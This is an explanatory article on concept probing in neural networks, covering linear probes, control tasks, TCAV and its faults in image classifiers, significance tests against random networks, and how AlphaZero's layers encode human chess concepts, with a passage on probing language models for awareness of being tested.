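# Do concept probing results transfer from game-playing and vision networks to language models?

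## What a concept probe measures and what could transfer

Concept probing is a way to read human-defined properties from a neural network. A researcher chooses a property of the input, such as "this picture contains stripes" or "this side still has both bishops", and records the network's internal numbers for many inputs. The researcher then trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the property from those numbers alone. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the property is decodable from the network.

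Language and vision researchers began using probes at about the same time. The earliest examples listed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) are two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to image classifiers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) then probed a program that had learned chess purely by playing against itself, and *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) applied probing methods from language research to the board game Hex. Researchers have since returned to language, and now look inside large language models for truthfulness, refusal or awareness of being tested. Games, images and text are very different inputs, and the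 networks that process them also differ, so a probing result from one field needs some argument before it can be applied to another.

### Activations and concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and computes a new list. In the AlphaZero network, the list after each layer has 16,384 entries, or 256 for each of the 64 squares. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from that list and adds its result to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. AlphaZero's layers also add their results to the previous activations, but they then set negative sums to zero.

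A concept is a function c(x) that assigns a value to every input x. In McGrath and colleagues' simplest example, the bishop pair, c(x) is 1 if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take whole-number values, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as a chess engine's score for the position. The function depends only on the input, not on the network or layer a researcher studies. In chess, a few lines of code can often compute c(x) exactly. No such code exists for "this statement is factual", so the values have to come from human labels or from how researchers built the dataset.

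### A linear probe worked by hand

Write z for the activations at one layer. For a concept with continuous values, a linear probe predicts

w·z + b,

that is, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. For a yes/no concept it passes the same sum through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples while the network itself stays frozen. With 16,384 weights a probe can easily fit accidents of its training set, so McGrath and colleagues also penalised large weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

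Suppose a layer has only two activations, z₁ and z₂, and training for the concept "striped" has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Four test pictures then give:

| Picture | Striped? | z₁ | z₂ | 2z₁ − z₂ − 1 | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| B | yes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| C | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| D | no | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe gets A, B and D right and C wrong, an accuracy of 75%. Another common score, AUROC, doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both striped pictures score above both plain ones, so the AUROC here is 1, and the error on C comes only from where the cut-off is set.

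For continuous concepts, the usual score is r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 2, its total squared error is 1. Always guessing the average, 2, gives a total squared error of 2, so r² is 0.5.

The weights also have a geometric meaning. The toy probe is undecided about pictures on the line 2z₁ − z₂ = 1, and w is perpendicular to that line, so w is the direction in which the score for "striped" rises fastest. Researchers who study image classifiers call such a vector a concept activation vector. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) compares it with the probes used in language research and finds that they differ mainly by convention. Vision researchers usually train a separate yes/no classifier for each concept,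 while language researchers usually train one classifier with many labels.

### Controls and selectivity

A probe with 92% accuracy may have learned much of the task itself instead of reading the concept from the network. A control shows what score a probe would reach if the network had learned nothing about the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using random labels as a control. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random grammatical tag, the same one each time the word occurs, and trained a fresh probe to predict these tags. A probe can do this well only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. The probe's selectivity is its real score minus its random-label score, so a probe with 92% on the concept and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 22 points.

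Hewitt and Liang tested probes for part-of-speech tagging on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one extra hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. The linear probe's higher selectivity is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

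Random labels are harder to use outside word-level tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control does not resemble language at all, since a word like "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and the best model for it only memorises. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend the idea to whole sentences. It is also hard to apply to chess. McGrath and colleagues gave chess positions random numbers as a control, but each position occurs only once in their data, so a probe has nothing to memorise that would help on new positions. That control can expose a faulty evaluation but is little help in detecting shortcuts. For Hex, Lovering and colleagues avoided this problem by rearranging the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns that matter in play.

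Two further controls replace the activations instead of the labels. One trains the probe on the raw input, and any improvement when the probe uses activations instead must come from the network's processing. The other trains the probe on an untrained network with random weights, because even random processing can help a linear probe. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. Hewitt and Liang's probes tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network and 96.6% on the second layer of trained ELMo. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

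### Why probes measure accessibility

A network's layers cannot add information about the input. If a layer's activations Z₂ depend only on the previous activations Z₁, and these depend only on the input X, then

I(X; Z₁) ≥ I(X; Z₂),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. It appears to make probing pointless, since everything a probe could find in layer 10 was already in the pixels or the board.

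Layers differ in how easily a simple probe can read the information they hold. For example, if two inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the concept is "exactly one of them is 1", no threshold on a weighted sum of a and b classifies all four cases correctly. If a layer then computes h, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, the sum a + b − 2h equals the concept exactly. The layer has added no information, because a and b already determine h, but a linear probe can now decode the concept perfectly. Alain and Bengio make the same point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

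Their measurements on ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 1,000 classes, show the effect at scale. The error rate of a linear probe for the picture's class fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block. A probe's score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe. Pimentel and colleagues instead argued for using the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. That is sound if the goal is to measure the amount of information. But by the inequality, a layer can never contain more information about a concept than the raw input does, and most people who probe a network want to know what its training has made easy to read.

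Factual truth does not fit this picture easily. The rules and the board are enough to determine whether a bishop pair is present, but the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" does not contain the facts that determine whether it is true. A network can make the answer easy for a probe to read only by using what training stored in its weights.

Accessibility also limits what a failed probe can show. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect test questions in a model's training data, reports the consensus that a failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place probed. In the example above, a linear probe fails on a and b even though they determine the concept completely.

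### The dead salmon test

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have the same weakness. It cites cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders (networks trained without labels to break activations into a few features) and even causal methods found plausible structure in networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, a simple probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive, even though all of BERT's weights had been randomised.

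The remedy it proposes is a significance test against random networks:

1. Train the probe on the real network and note its score.
2. Randomise the network's weights, train a new probe on the result and note that score. Repeat this B times.
3. Count how many random networks scored at least as well as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

The result is a p-value. If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, it is 4/101, or about 0.04.

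On trained BERT, probes for the sentiment of reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places, and compared its trained layers with randomised ones that kept the same word embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an r² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model does build some spatial structure, but much of the location information a probe finds in it was already in the word embeddings.

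BERT and Pythia-160m are tiny by today's standards, so their individual results are weak evidence about current systems. A layer can also fail the test and still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own part-of-speech result, where much of the information is in the token embeddings and is still present after random layers. The test isolates what training added to the network, and what it measures depends on whether the embeddings are randomised or kept.

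### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can easily detect a concept that plays no part in a network's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by changing the training data. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense still scored 82.8% on one of their recurrent networks, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would score 50%.

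Much of this came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. In a related comparison, starting from random embeddings cut the tense score from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the embeddings don't explain all of it. In an artificial task with strings of letters, Ravichander and colleagues added the letter c to half the strings at random. The letter had no bearing on the right answer, yet a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer internal units kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason. The experiments did not include transformers, but large language models also have spare capacity.

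To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the training data, the input or the activations and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the concept. Changing the activations is the most direct method, but McGrath and colleagues point out that the edited activations may be so unlike anything the network normally computes that the rest of the network produces nonsense. The issue is still open enough that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

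### A finding, a procedure or a trained probe

"Probing results transfer" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The finding transfers if human concepts can be decoded from language models, as they can from game-playing and vision networks. This is a claim about what training tends to produce, so it can hold even if every detail of the encoding differs.

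The procedure transfers if the same combination of labelled examples, linear probe, scores and controls gives trustworthy answers in the new setting. The controls are the part most likely to fail. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a popular way to measure whether language models recognise that they are being tested. The method subtracts the average activations on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test, and uses the difference as a direction. Because these directions are not trained on the examples used to score them, the random-label control of 2019 does not carry over unchanged. Noël instead used a direction containing no information about testing as a control. It reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the test and non-test examples also differ in surface form. *Excess Separability* similarly recommends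 that researchers report the strongest classifier they can build from surface differences alone, alongside the random-label control. Such differences are easier to balance by design in a chess dataset than in a collection of texts.

The trained probe transfers if its weights work on a different network, or on different inputs, without retraining. This is the strictest sense of transfer. Suppose a second network computes the same two activations as the toy network but stores them in the opposite order. A probe retrained on the second network decodes "striped" just as accurately. The old weights, however, now give picture A a score of 2·1 − 3 − 1 = −2 and classify it as plain, and they get only one of the four pictures right instead of three. Real networks routinely differ in this way. Alain and Bengio note that two training runs of the same design can assign entirely different roles to corresponding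 neurons. If the second network has a different number of activations, the old weights cannot be applied.

Even within a single network, the direction found for a concept can change with the inputs used to build it. Noël built directions for awareness of testing in ten language models and compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions built from the same wording on different halves of the examples had a cosine of 0.9995. When only the wording used to tell the model that it was in a test or in ordinary use changed, the average cosine fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

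## Image classifiers: concept activation vectors and their known faults

Directions like the ones Noël compared in language models have a longer history in image classification. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) and a method that uses it, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). TCAV is meant to show whether stripes, for example, push a network towards the answer "zebra", as well as whether they are decodable from the network. Many later methods build on TCAV, and other researchers have since found faults in it.

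### How TCAV works

To test whether a trained classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect some striped images and some random images. They need not come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the CAV, v, which points towards the striped images.
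4. For a picture of a zebra, compute how fast the network's score for "zebra" changes as the activations move a tiny distance along v. This rate is the directional derivative, ∇h·v. Here h is the function that the rest of the network computes from this layer to the zebra score, and ∇h, its gradient, lists how fast h changes with each activation.
5. Do the same for every zebra picture. The TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive derivative.
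6. Repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

For a layer with two activations, suppose the gradient of the zebra score for one picture is (0.3, −0.1) and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). The directional derivative is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.10, so a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If 83 of 100 zebra pictures give a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.83. Only the sign counts, so a picture with a derivative of 0.0001 adds as much to the TCAV score as one with a derivative of 10.

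The last step guards against meaningless directions, since a linear classifier will produce a vector even for two sets of random images. Kim and colleagues assumed that such vectors score 0.5 on average. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the scores of CAVs trained on random images and uses them as the baseline.

### Testing the method against a known answer

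Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions, where a network that had learned to read captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV scores for the image were high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV scores for the image also rose.

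They also showed 50 people saliency maps for two of these networks. These maps mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. Participants correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a medical example, the network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. TCAV gave aneurysms a fairly high score for grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which fits the TCAV result, but unlike in the caption experiment, no one independently checked what the network used.

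### What image classification supplies

TCAV benefits from three features of image classification. The first is fixed input size. An image classifier normally receives every picture at the same width and height, so a layer always produces the same number of activations. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, each activation also belongs to a fixed region. A researcher can therefore train the linear classifier on all of a layer's activations without first deciding how to combine lists of different lengths.

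People can also check both the examples and the finished CAV by eye. Using just 30 pictures per concept from an image search, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. When they ranked striped pictures by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

Finally, an image classifier's output classes are human concepts. The class "zebra" has a single score, so it is obvious which score to use for the directional derivative, and most people have an idea of what should affect that score. A language model produces a score for every possible next token, and a researcher must first decide which of these scores, if any, represents the behaviour of interest.

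### Does a positive derivative show that the network uses a concept?

The directional derivative tests whether the network uses the concept, because it measures how the output responds to a change in the activations. But it describes only an infinitesimal change. Suppose moving a distance t along the CAV changes the class score by 0.1t − 0.2t². The derivative at t = 0 is 0.1, which counts as positive, but moving a distance of 1 lowers the score by 0.1.

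Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested TCAV's derivative against a known effect. They trained a network to detect cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, after raising the contrast of the cancerous images so that the network could learn contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. At the earliest of four layers, the derivative ranked only 45% of image pairs correctly by sensitivity to contrast, slightly worse than chance. At the three later layers, it ranked 68% to 70% correctly. Their own method, which measures the change in output after a step of finite length along the CAV, ranked 83% to 92% correctly.

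A longer step may produce the unnatural activations that McGrath and colleagues worried about, but results in the contrast experiment stayed similar for step sizes from 0.1 to 100.

The t-test was a bigger problem. Pfau and colleagues applied TCAV to pairs that should be unrelated, such as colours and the class "apron", or textures and "great white shark". TCAV reported a significant effect at every layer they tested. They replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains new CAVs on the shuffled data and counts how often these score at least as extremely as the real one. The dead salmon test uses similar logic. Combining the permutation test with the finite step and correcting for multiple tests brought the false positive rate to 0%. For sharks and textures, before that correction, the permutation test alone lowered the rate from 100% to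 60%, and adding the finite step lowered it to 13%. Calling these results false positives is a judgement, because nobody knows for certain that the network ignores colour when it classifies aprons. Even so, a test that finds an effect everywhere can't show which concepts matter to the network.

### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Even a perfect test of sensitivity to a direction can mislead if the direction doesn't match the concept. Nicolson and colleagues examined three ways a CAV can differ from its label. Much of their evidence comes from Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes in which the researchers control how concepts and classes are related.

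**Layers.** If CAVs at two layers meant the same thing, adding the first to the earlier activations would have the same effect as adding the second to the later ones. With f as the computation between the layers, this requires

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. A simple case shows why it fails. Many networks set negative numbers to zero. If a = 1 and v₁ = 1, the output of that operation rises from 1 to 2, but if a = −2 it stays at 0, so no single v₂ fits both inputs. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly along v₁, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

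TCAV scores from different layers can therefore contradict each other. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the CAVs were more than 93% accurate at every layer. The researchers measured agreement with a score that is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ResNet-50 scores were 0.5 or lower. The researchers recommend computing CAVs at several layers, which exposes disagreements but doesn't show which layer's score is correct.

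A CAV can be entangled, meaning that it also represents concepts that tend to occur with the intended one. In one version of the Elements dataset, every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could also have other colours. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became slightly similar, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition does not mention colour. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used redness. Perfect accuracy does not rule this out, because redness was evidence for a triangle in that dataset. Either way, the score does not distinguish the two concepts. The researchers recommend checking whether the cosine similarities between CAVs of related concepts make sense, and remembering that a high score may be due to one of these other concepts.

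**Position.** Because the classifier in step 3 gives separate weights to each region of the picture, a CAV trained on images with stripes on the left represents "stripes on the left". The remedy is to map the total size of the CAV's weights in each region. Nicolson and colleagues used the same property to test whether a network's response to stripes depended on where they were, by comparing CAVs for the left and right sides.

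Researchers applied these checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma. They built CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, so most people could not have checked the examples by eye. With random images as the negative examples, the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negative examples were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. However, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared the same negative examples. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could support meaningful TCAV scores. CAVs for simple distractions such as rulers and dark corners were 80% to 90% accurate, yet "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another.

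### Variation between random samples

The random images in step 1 are another source of error. A researcher may get a TCAV score of 0.7 with one random set and 0.5 with the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images.

Using more random images does not always make the TCAV score steadier. For some pictures the directional derivative is close to zero. More random images make its fluctuations smaller, but if they are centred on zero, the sign is still positive in about half of the runs, and the score counts only signs. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant as the number of random images grew. Averaging the score over s independent runs divides its variance by s. With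 2,000 random images, for example, 20 runs of 100 give a steadier score than one run of 2,000. A researcher who needs the direction itself, for instance for steering, should instead use as many images as possible in one run.

For that purpose they recommend replacing the linear classifier with a difference of averages. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average activations of all images from the average for the concept images, which is 46.4 times faster on average than training a classifier. The two methods give the same direction if both sets of activations follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction. Real activations may not meet that condition, but the CAVs were similar in practice. Speed matters because layers have grown, from 100,352 activations in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 to 1,049,600 in the last layer of EVA-02,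 a recent vision transformer.

The 1/N rule also held for tabular data, BERT and SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, so this fault and its remedy carry over from images to text. But low variance means only that repeated runs agree. In the melanoma example, more images of the same kind would have made the wrong direction more stable.

### Do vision transformers keep a concept in one direction?

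In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) names two assumptions behind concept vectors: that a linear boundary can separate the activations of different concepts, and that a single vector can capture most of what a concept means. High probe accuracy supports only the first. Pfau and colleagues tested the second in a convolutional network, using pairs of images with and without a change in the concept. Depending on the layer, the best single direction reproduced the resulting activation changes with 37% to 84% accuracy for contrast, but only 24% to 44% for textures.

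Many current vision models are transformers. They cut a picture into patches, treat each patch as a token, and usually add a class token that collects information about the whole picture. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 vision models, mostly recent and many of them transformers, on ten concept changes. For the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each kind of image, they matched pictures of two with the most similar pictures of three, subtracted the activations and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then checked whether other pairs changed along that direction more than random pairs did, first in the same kind of image and then in the others.

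| Concept change | Tests passed within one kind of image | Tests passed across kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten concepts | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Almost every model had a direction for each concept within one kind of image, but the direction often changed from one kind to another. Directions carried over best for concepts that keep the same visual cues. A horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, but the number three can appear as a digit or as three fingers, which look nothing alike.

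Training also made a difference. In a transformer trained only to classify images, the direction for "two to three" failed to carry over in 8 of 12 combinations. In CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, it carried over in all 12. Captions are a plausible reason, since the word "three" can describe both digits and fingers, but Sonthalia and colleagues did not investigate the cause. A direction can also pass the test without closely matching individual changes. In CLIP, the average cosine between the direction and individual changes was 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of image and only 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds.

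In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew scenes with people and animals at known positions and used them to probe DINOv3, a transformer trained on unlabelled images. Linear probes recovered the positions with an r² of 0.88, compared with at most 0.66 for an untrained copy of the network. Predicting the activations from the positions gave an r² of only 0.18, about a third of the maximum possible with so few numbers. The positions therefore did not linearly explain most of the variation in the activations. This rules out the network being organised mainly around these concepts, but a concept can still have its own direction without dominating the network.

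Their test of transfer bears more directly on single directions. They drew the same layouts in two styles, an underwater world and a Western one. Probes trained and tested on the same style had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions. On the other style, the correlation fell to 0.65, compared with 0.23 for the untrained network, so the directions were partly shared. But the predicted values in the new style were far less accurate than always guessing the average, with an r² as low as −58.8. After the researchers rescaled the outputs using half of the new images, r² rose to 0.16 for transfer one way and 0.31 for the other. Sonthalia and colleagues also had to find a new midpoint, from five images per class, before they could use a direction as a probe on another kind of image. In both studies, the directions partly transferred to the new images, but the probes needed adjusting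 before they worked.

The older faults also reappear in transformers. In a preliminary test, Nicolson and colleagues found that TCAV scores depended on position in ViT-B/16, an early vision transformer, though less than in ResNet-50. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) takes a method that locates object parts well in convolutional networks and applies it to the same transformer's patch tokens. The method still located some colours and textures correctly, but not parts or poses, and deleting the concepts from the patches had almost no effect on the output. The paper recommends using the class token instead, so the failure may be due to the choice of tokens.

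*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) questions whether a concept is a direction. It used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,000 visual concepts from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and found patterns that a sparse sum of independent directions does not explain well. It proposes that a concept is a bounded region around typical examples. A linear probe could still detect such a concept, but moving the activations far enough along the probe's direction would take them out of the region instead of strengthening the concept. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from a single model.

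## AlphaZero: human chess concepts in a network that never saw human games

Image classifiers learn from photographs that people took and labelled, so a direction for "striped" or "dog" in such a network may only reflect that human input. The same objection applies to language models, which learn from human writing. McGrath and colleagues therefore studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without human data, by playing against itself, and became stronger than any person at all three. Earlier networks with readable concepts did not outperform people and might have been easier to understand for that reason, a doubt that AlphaZero's strength removed. McGrath and colleagues argued that if human concepts turned up in AlphaZero, they would probably turn up in other capable networks too.

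### The network and its input

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program called Monte Carlo tree search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves. During training, the search ran 800 simulations per move, and the network learned to predict both the search's preferred moves and the games' final results. McGrath and colleagues probed only the network, so their results concern what it computes before any search.

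The network's input consists of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Twelve mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand in the current position, and similar sets cover the previous seven positions. The remaining grids record repeated positions, castling rights, whose turn it is and how many moves have passed. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so when it is Black's turn, the program turns the board around and puts Black's pieces in the grids that would otherwise hold White's. A concept such as "the side to move has both bishops" is therefore encoded the same way for either colour.

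Twenty blocks then process the input, each producing 16,384 activations. Each block has two convolutions, which combine a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop in one corner takes several blocks to reach the opposite corner. After the last block, the network splits into a policy head, which outputs move probabilities, and a value head, which estimates the game's result. The probes covered the 20 blocks but not the heads.

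### Labels from a chess engine

Chess has an unusual supply of exact labels for concepts. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, evaluates positions using hand-written functions for concepts such as king safety, mobility, space and threats. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from these functions and programmed another 116 themselves. Most of the 116 are specific patterns, such as forks (one piece attacking two more valuable ones), pins, open files and weak pawns.

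The researchers took positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human games, and removed duplicates. They trained each probe for a continuous concept on 100,000 positions, used another 30,000 to set the penalty on its weights, and kept 30,000 more for the final test. For yes/no concepts, they balanced positive and negative examples, which left 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept.

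AlphaZero trained on its own games, so positions from human games differ from those it normally processed. But researchers could test every version of the network on the same positions, so a change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

Training a probe for a continuous concept meant minimising

(1/N) Σ (prediction − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|.

The first part is the average squared error over N positions. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe must predict from a small part of the layer. For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8, and guessing scores 0.

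### What, when and where

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at every block, using many checkpoints from the network's million training steps. They call the resulting grid of scores a what-when-where plot, because it shows what concept a probe can decode, when in training it becomes decodable and where in the network. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, they point out that each grid has two controls at its edges, the raw input at layer zero and the untrained network at training step zero.

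The plots show several patterns:

| Concept | How well the probes decoded it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | Very poorly early in training; r² above 0.75 after 10 blocks from 64,000 steps on |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Better and better through the whole trained network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Best in an early block of the trained network, then much worse |
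| One side's piece count | Easily everywhere, even from the raw input |
| Own pawns on squares of the same colour as one's only bishop | Poorly even at the best point |

Many concepts became much easier to decode at around 32,000 training steps. In the trained network, probe scores typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. The result for Stockfish's total score is the most striking because that score combines all the engine's other concepts and AlphaZero had no access to it. The r² was 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, so the network's activations and Stockfish's evaluation are closely related but not equivalent.

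The mate-threat result suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from search. The label is positive when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Predicting it requires information about moves that are not yet possible in the actual position.

Scores for threats and for Stockfish's "imbalance", which compares the mix of pieces on each side, peaked early in the network and then fell. Later blocks may use this information and discard it, or they may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last block would therefore miss much of what the network computes earlier. The choice of layer also mattered for image classifiers, where concept vectors from neighbouring layers sometimes gave opposite answers.

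Material, the total value of a side's pieces, shows how much a probing score depends on the kind of probe. A simple count gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The difference between the two sides' totals is exactly a weighted sum of the input grids, so a linear probe without a penalty could compute it from the raw input. The penalised probes could not, because this would take hundreds of non-zero weights. They predicted the difference well only from the activations of trained networks, and did better in later blocks, which suggests that training concentrates it in a few activations.

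Stockfish's material score includes adjustments that depend on the position. After about 100,000 training steps, this score became harder to decode from the later blocks. The network appears to keep the simple balance of material but not Stockfish's adjustments to it. Analysts of AlphaZero's games had already suggested that it values uneven exchanges of pieces differently from Stockfish.

### Do the concepts match how AlphaZero plays?

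McGrath and colleagues also reversed the direction of prediction and estimated AlphaZero's output from the human concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b).

Here v is the network's estimate of the result, c is the list of concept values for a position, and tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. When c contained only the difference between the players' counts of each piece type, the weights approached the usual textbook values after 128,000 training steps. When c contained six of Stockfish's broader concepts, material became important first, and king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Imbalance ended with a weight near zero, which is consistent with its disappearance from the later blocks.

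Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, provided a partly independent check. Before he saw the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main improvement in king safety. Material and king safety gained weight in the regression in roughly the same order.

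A second training run produced very similar what-when-where plots, so the order in which concepts emerge is not specific to one run. Move probabilities varied more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply 86% to 89%. Networks with similar decodable concepts can therefore assign high probabilities to different moves.

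All of this evidence is correlational. Later work on Stockfish and Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, tested directly whether editing a decodable concept changes the program's move.

### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions, made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange.

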